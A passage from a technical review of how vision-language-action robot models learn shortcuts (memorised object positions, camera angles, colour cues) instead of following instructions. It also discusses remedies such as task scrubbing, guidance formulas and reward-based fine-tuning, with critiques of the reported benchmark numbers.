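*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) explains why training allows this. Once a model has the image *v*, the instruction ℓ can add only a limited amount of information about the action *a*:

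I(*a*; ℓ | *v*) ≤ H(ℓ | *v*)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If two tasks are equally common in a scene, this is 1 bit. If one of them accounts for 99% of the demonstrations, it is only 0.08 bits, so a model that ignores the instruction does almost as well in training as one that follows it.

Fang and colleagues then kept the scenes but asked for different objects, many of which had appeared only in the background during training. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7% of trials and the object from the original task in 83.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 30.8% and 65.6%. Touching an object is a lenient measure of choosing it, because a robot can touch both objects in one trial. In one group of tasks, π0's two rates add up to 108%, so it must have touched both in at least 8% of trials.

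When the researchers removed the original task's object from one group of scenes, the three models touched the requested object in 64.4% of trials on average, up from 39.0%, and their success rate rose from 20% to 40%. This is like the red-cube test on the simulated arms in reverse, except that here the distractor attracts the arm because it was the target in training, whatever its colour. Removing an unrelated object instead would show how much of the improvement comes from a less crowded scene.

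### A red block in place of an apple

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces BeTTER, a benchmark that changes familiar simulated tasks to test what a model relies on. The researchers tested π0.5, GR00T-N1.6 and Being-H0.5 on it. In one task, the robot had to pack a red apple into a lunchbox. When they put a red block where the apple had been, the models often grasped the block, although π0.5 rejected it in 85% of trials.

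The block had the apple's colour and position, so the test can't show which one drew the arm to the block. Putting a blue block in the same place would help to separate the effects of colour and position. The researchers blame a combination of memorised positions and poor object recognition.

The scene also contained no apple, whereas the red ball stayed in view in the red-cube test. In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on their own picking tasks, then asked it for objects that weren't in the scene. The model still reached for some object in 99% of trials and lifted one in 66%. A robot that does this would probably have picked up the red block even if it had been another colour. The same model's 85% rejection rate in BeTTER suggests that this behaviour depends heavily on the scene and on the demonstrations used in the last stage of training.

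BeTTER also measures how often robots choose the wrong object in clutter. In a desk-tidying task, the robots had to throw away things like crumpled napkins and leave computer mice and intact mugs alone. When the objects were in unfamiliar positions, all three models aimed a substantial share of their grasps at things they should have left. π0.5's ability to reject the red block evidently didn't carry over to this task.

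This wrong-object rate counts only attempted grasps. If a robot stalls in 10 of 20 trials, grasps the right object in 5 and the wrong one in 5, its wrong-object rate is 50%, although it grasped the wrong object in only a quarter of all trials. A model that often stalls can therefore look worse on this measure than one that always grasps something, even if both grasp the wrong object in the same share of trials.

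### Errors that come from position and wording

Another BeTTER test gave the robot a choice between two objects, one above the other in the scene. The instruction identified the target either by position or by colour. The researchers combined instructions and layouts in ways that the models had not met in training, but used only objects and locations that they had. These are the shares of trials in which each model grasped the correct object:

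| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

GR00T-N1.6's 5% is far worse than guessing. In training, "red" had always gone with a downward movement, but in this test the red object was at the top. The model apparently moved down whenever the instruction contained "red", without checking where the red object was. It had learned to connect a word with a movement, which can be mistaken for a failure to recognise colour.

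Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction. The red object was the upper one, so its 95% score for "red" isn't evidence that it recognises red. π0.5 often stalled, perhaps because the word and the image suggested opposite movements that cancelled out. All the scores are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 trials each. If so, π0.5's scores are all compatible with guessing.

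*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested separately how the scene and the wording of the instruction affected six models. The first test swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but left the instruction unchanged. Five models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been in training, whatever was there now. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

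The researchers then left the objects in place and asked for a different one. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA still went to the original task's location. π0, a variant of it and usually π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been in its own training scenes. The instruction did affect where these three models moved, but mostly by selecting a location learned in training.

π0.5 apparently could locate the moved object, because the parts of the network that process the object's name attended to its new position. To find out whether this information affected the arm, the researchers blocked two routes from the instruction to the movement. Blocking the route through the image reduced correct reaches from 29 of 200 (by a stricter count) to none. Blocking the direct route, which bypasses the image, increased them to 64. So the model was using the object's location, but the remembered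 place usually overrode it. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route left 199 of 200 reaches intact, so an ordinary test would not reveal the conflict.

The researchers used these results to strengthen the first route and suppress the second while the robot was moving. In a larger set of tests with moved objects, π0.5's success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8%.

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, varied how far objects could move in both training and testing. A simulated arm had to grasp one of five household objects. SmolVLA succeeded 90% of the time when each object stayed within a 4 by 6 cm region, but only 2% of the time when objects could be anywhere on the table, even after training on 100,000 demonstrations.

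With random placement, the arm grasped an object in only 12% of trials, so most failures came from not grasping anything rather than from choosing the wrong object. If it had chosen at random among the five objects each time it grasped one, it would have got the right one in 2.4% of all trials. Its actual success rate was about the same, so the result shows no sign that it used the instruction.

A further test gives clearer evidence of memorised positions. Each object appeared in three of five small regions in training and in the other two at test time. Success fell from 44% to zero. The arm still grasped something in 31 of 100 trials. Random choice would have picked the requested object in about six of those, but the arm never did. This suggests that it went to the places where it had learned to find that object, which now held other things.

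### Tests with similar objects

Zhao and colleagues come closer to testing colour. In one of their simulated tasks, the target appeared with two other objects of the same category that differed from it in colour, size, shape or material, and the instruction named the distinguishing property. π0.5 reached the correct object in 81% of trials, GR00T N1.7 in 76% and π0 in 44%, where choosing at random would give 33%. A large pre-trained model can therefore learn to distinguish similar objects fairly well from only 100 demonstrations of the task. The scores combine all four properties, so they don't show whether colour was easier or harder to use than shape.

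The researchers also tested π0.5 on a physical robot, with at least five distractors that looked like the target or had a similar use. After training on 200 real demonstrations, the robot reached the correct object in 19 of 50 trials. Adding 2,000 simulated demonstrations with more varied objects raised this to 34, but the robot lifted the object in only 18.

*Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) tested a physical robot that had to put a carrot on a plate of a named colour, with a plate of another colour beside it. Four models succeeded in 0%, 0%, 8% and 20% of trials. The best model succeeded in 36% of trials with no distractor and 32% with a cloth as the distractor. The scores are all multiples of 4%, so they probably come from 25 trials each. The difference between 32% and 20% would then be only three trials, which is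 weak evidence that a similar plate is more distracting than a cloth.

In an experiment by Kabir and colleagues, six distractors with the target's colour harmed performance far more than six with its shape. This remains the best evidence that colour can mislead robot models trained on demonstrations.

A distractor can also cause failures even when the robot doesn't reach for it. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) reports wrong-object attempts separately from success. When the researchers added distractors to a simulated carrot-and-plate task, one model's success rate fell from 36% to 22% and another's from 50% to 31%. The models tried to grasp the wrong object in less than 3% of trials. They mostly approached the carrot and then failed to grasp or place it.

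### How datasets create shortcuts

Large robot datasets combine many smaller collections, each usually recorded in one laboratory with its own cameras, objects and tasks. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, argue that this creates shortcuts, because anything that identifies the laboratory also indicates the likely task. They asked three models to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one collection. All three instead reached for a can of Coke, as in a task found only in another collection.

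They measure the connection between the task and an irrelevant cue, such as the camera angle, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each fully determines the other). For two equally large collections that share no tasks and no camera angles, the value is

4 / (*C* + 4)

where *C* is the total variety of tasks and angles within the two collections, measured in bits. If each collection has one task and one angle, *C* is zero and the value is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, *C* is 8 and the value drops to 1/3.

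In this second case, the angle still identifies which collection a picture comes from, and so rules out half the tasks, even with more variety. The added variety only means the model has to learn more information that the angle doesn't provide. The angle stops being a clue only if the collections share tasks or angles.

Xing and colleagues recorded some object positions in LIBERO from one range of camera angles and the rest from another, then swapped the angles in the test. When the angles varied little, the three models they tested relied completely on the angle and never succeeded. Widening each range, or bringing the two ranges closer together, reduced this reliance and produced some successes. But when the researchers gave every task its own angle, increasing the number from two to ten, one model's success rate dropped to zero because each angle had become a clue to its task.

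The researchers also trained π0 on a physical robot with two objects, each recorded by a different camera. When they swapped the cameras, the robot succeeded in 20% of trials. Its "shortcut degree", a score people gave based on how much it performed the wrong task, was 0.6. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both cameras raised success to 75% and reduced the shortcut degree to zero, although the third object never appeared in the test.

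Some of this improvement could come from having more demonstrations. However, the researchers also used an image generator to show the existing demonstrations from the other camera's position. This raised success to 55% and reduced the shortcut degree to 0.15 without new recordings of the robot, so linking the two cameras evidently mattered.

In another experiment on a physical robot, Xing and colleagues digitally swapped objects between the recorded scenes, which lowered the shortcut degree from 0.8 to 0.25. These experiments show how a dataset can create a shortcut but, as the researchers acknowledge, they don't identify which shortcuts models learn from the large public datasets.

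### Scrubbing visual cues

Gerigk and colleagues tried to remove such shortcuts without collecting new data. Their cue-conflict test swaps the visual cues of two tasks, and their shortcut rate is the share of these trials in which the robot attempts the task that the cue suggests.

Their method, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to guess the task from the model's image features. The classifier learns to guess correctly, while the layers that produce the features change in whatever way makes its guesses worse. The total loss is

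L = L(action) + *w* × L(task)

where *w* sets the strength of the effect, and training reverses the sign of the second term's gradient when it reaches the image layers. The image features keep changing, so the instruction becomes the more dependable guide to the task.

| Model and cue | Shortcut rate before | Shortcut rate after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, camera angle | 99% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
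| π0.5, camera angle | 100% | 28% | 0% | 28% |
| SmolVLA, camera angle | 0% | 0% | 10% | 73% |
| SmolVLA, cup colour | 0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 95% |
| SmolVLA-V1, cup colour | 17.5% | 0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| SmolVLA-V1, cup colour and background | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The first three rows come from simulation. With SmolVLA, the robot had a 10% success rate before scrubbing but never attempted the wrong task, so the low rate is not evidence of a shortcut. Scrubbing still raised the success rate to 73%, which means some of the method's benefit must come from something other than removing shortcuts.

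The last three rows come from a physical robot that had to place a cup on the left or right. In training, a purple cup always went left and a green one right. SmolVLA-V1, which uses an older pre-trained network than SmolVLA, followed the cup's colour in only 17.5% of trials. When a blue towel in the background also indicated the task, SmolVLA-V1 followed the cues every time. The colour of an object in the robot's hand was a much weaker shortcut than a change to the whole scene, at least for these two models.

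These models learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone don't determine how strong a shortcut becomes. Model size doesn't explain the differences either. SmolVLA is much smaller than π0 and π0.5, but it was the least prone to shortcuts in the camera tests.

After scrubbing, a new classifier could still identify the task from the image features, so the cue was still available even though the model no longer used it.

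The method is probably somewhat less effective than these results suggest, because the researchers chose *w* partly by checking success with swapped cues. Scrubbing failed for one of π0.5's three training seeds, which kept a shortcut rate of about 90%. Scrubbing also reduced that model's success with the original cues from 66% to 45%. On the physical robot, the researchers trained only one model per condition and ran 40 trials with swapped cues.

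*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to test a different remedy for camera shortcuts. The model learns to predict what will happen next, in a form that stays the same when the camera or background changes. On swapped camera angles, the shortcut degree fell from 0.73 to 0.05 and success rose from zero to 58%.

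### Comparing predictions with and without the objects

Some methods correct a model's movements while the robot is running. Zhou, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TAG*, have the model predict a movement twice, once from the normal image and once from an image with the objects erased. If *v*(full) and *v*(erased) are the two predictions, the robot uses

*v* = *v*(erased) + *w* × (*v*(full) − *v*(erased))

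When *w* is 1, this is the normal prediction. Suppose the model predicts a move of 4 cm to the right with the objects in view and 2 cm without them. When *w* is 1.5, the robot moves 2 + 1.5 × (4 − 2) = 5 cm, so the objects have more influence and the background has less.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on VLABench, where a simulated robot must pick out a particular playing card, mahjong tile, toy, fruit or painting from similar ones. They report that π0.5's average success rate rose from 29.4% to 55.4%. However, the paper gives two conflicting sets of scores for the five tasks, and the other set averages 61.2%. The improvement is large either way, but the scores for individual tasks are unreliable.

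It isn't obvious why the formula should help with similar objects. The erased image usually contains only the background, so the difference between the predictions includes the influence of every card on the table, not just the target card. Increasing *w* strengthens all of these influences. Erasing only the target would isolate its influence, but erasing it live left small errors in each frame, and average success on LIBERO was 64.5%, compared with 97.9% for the fixed background.

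Much of the benefit may come from training. The researchers erased the target in 10% of the training images, which could teach the model to connect its movements more closely with the target. On LIBERO, the original model succeeded 95.2% of the time. The retrained model reached 97.1% with *w* at 1, when the correction has no effect, and 97.5% with *w* at 1.25, so most of that gain came from retraining. Running the card and tile tasks with *w* at 1 would show whether the same is true with similar distractors.

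Fang and colleagues use the same formula but remove the instruction instead of the objects. When a separately trained model provided the prediction without instructions, π0.5 touched the requested object in 46.3% of trials, up from 30.8%. The method strengthens whatever effect the instruction has, including any tendency to send the arm to a remembered place, so it is better suited to models that ignore the instruction than to models that misuse it.

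*StageCraft* (2026) changes the scene instead of the robot's model. It uses a vision-language model to identify, from a few recorded attempts, which objects interfere with the task, then moves them before the robot starts. This could help a robot that confuses red objects, but it doesn't remove the shortcut from the robot's model.

### Further training with reward

Some researchers now use reward to further train models that have learned from demonstrations, which makes the models more comparable to the red-ball arms. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compared this with further training on demonstrations in simulated pick-and-place tasks. The models trained with reward handled unfamiliar objects and instructions better and carried out movements more reliably, but they coped with visual changes only about as well as the models given more demonstrations. *Many Ways to Succeed*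 (2026) also describes the gains in this line of research as mainly in understanding and execution.

Peng and colleagues used reward to train models in scenes with one distractor, then tested them with two, four, six and eight. Models penalised for reacting to distractors also learned faster, reaching 90% success in familiar scenes after 80 training steps instead of about 240. But the researchers sampled the distractors from general sets of objects, so the test provides little evidence about distractors that share the target's colour.

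No published study appears to have trained such a model with reward and then tested it with distractors matched to the target in colour or shape.
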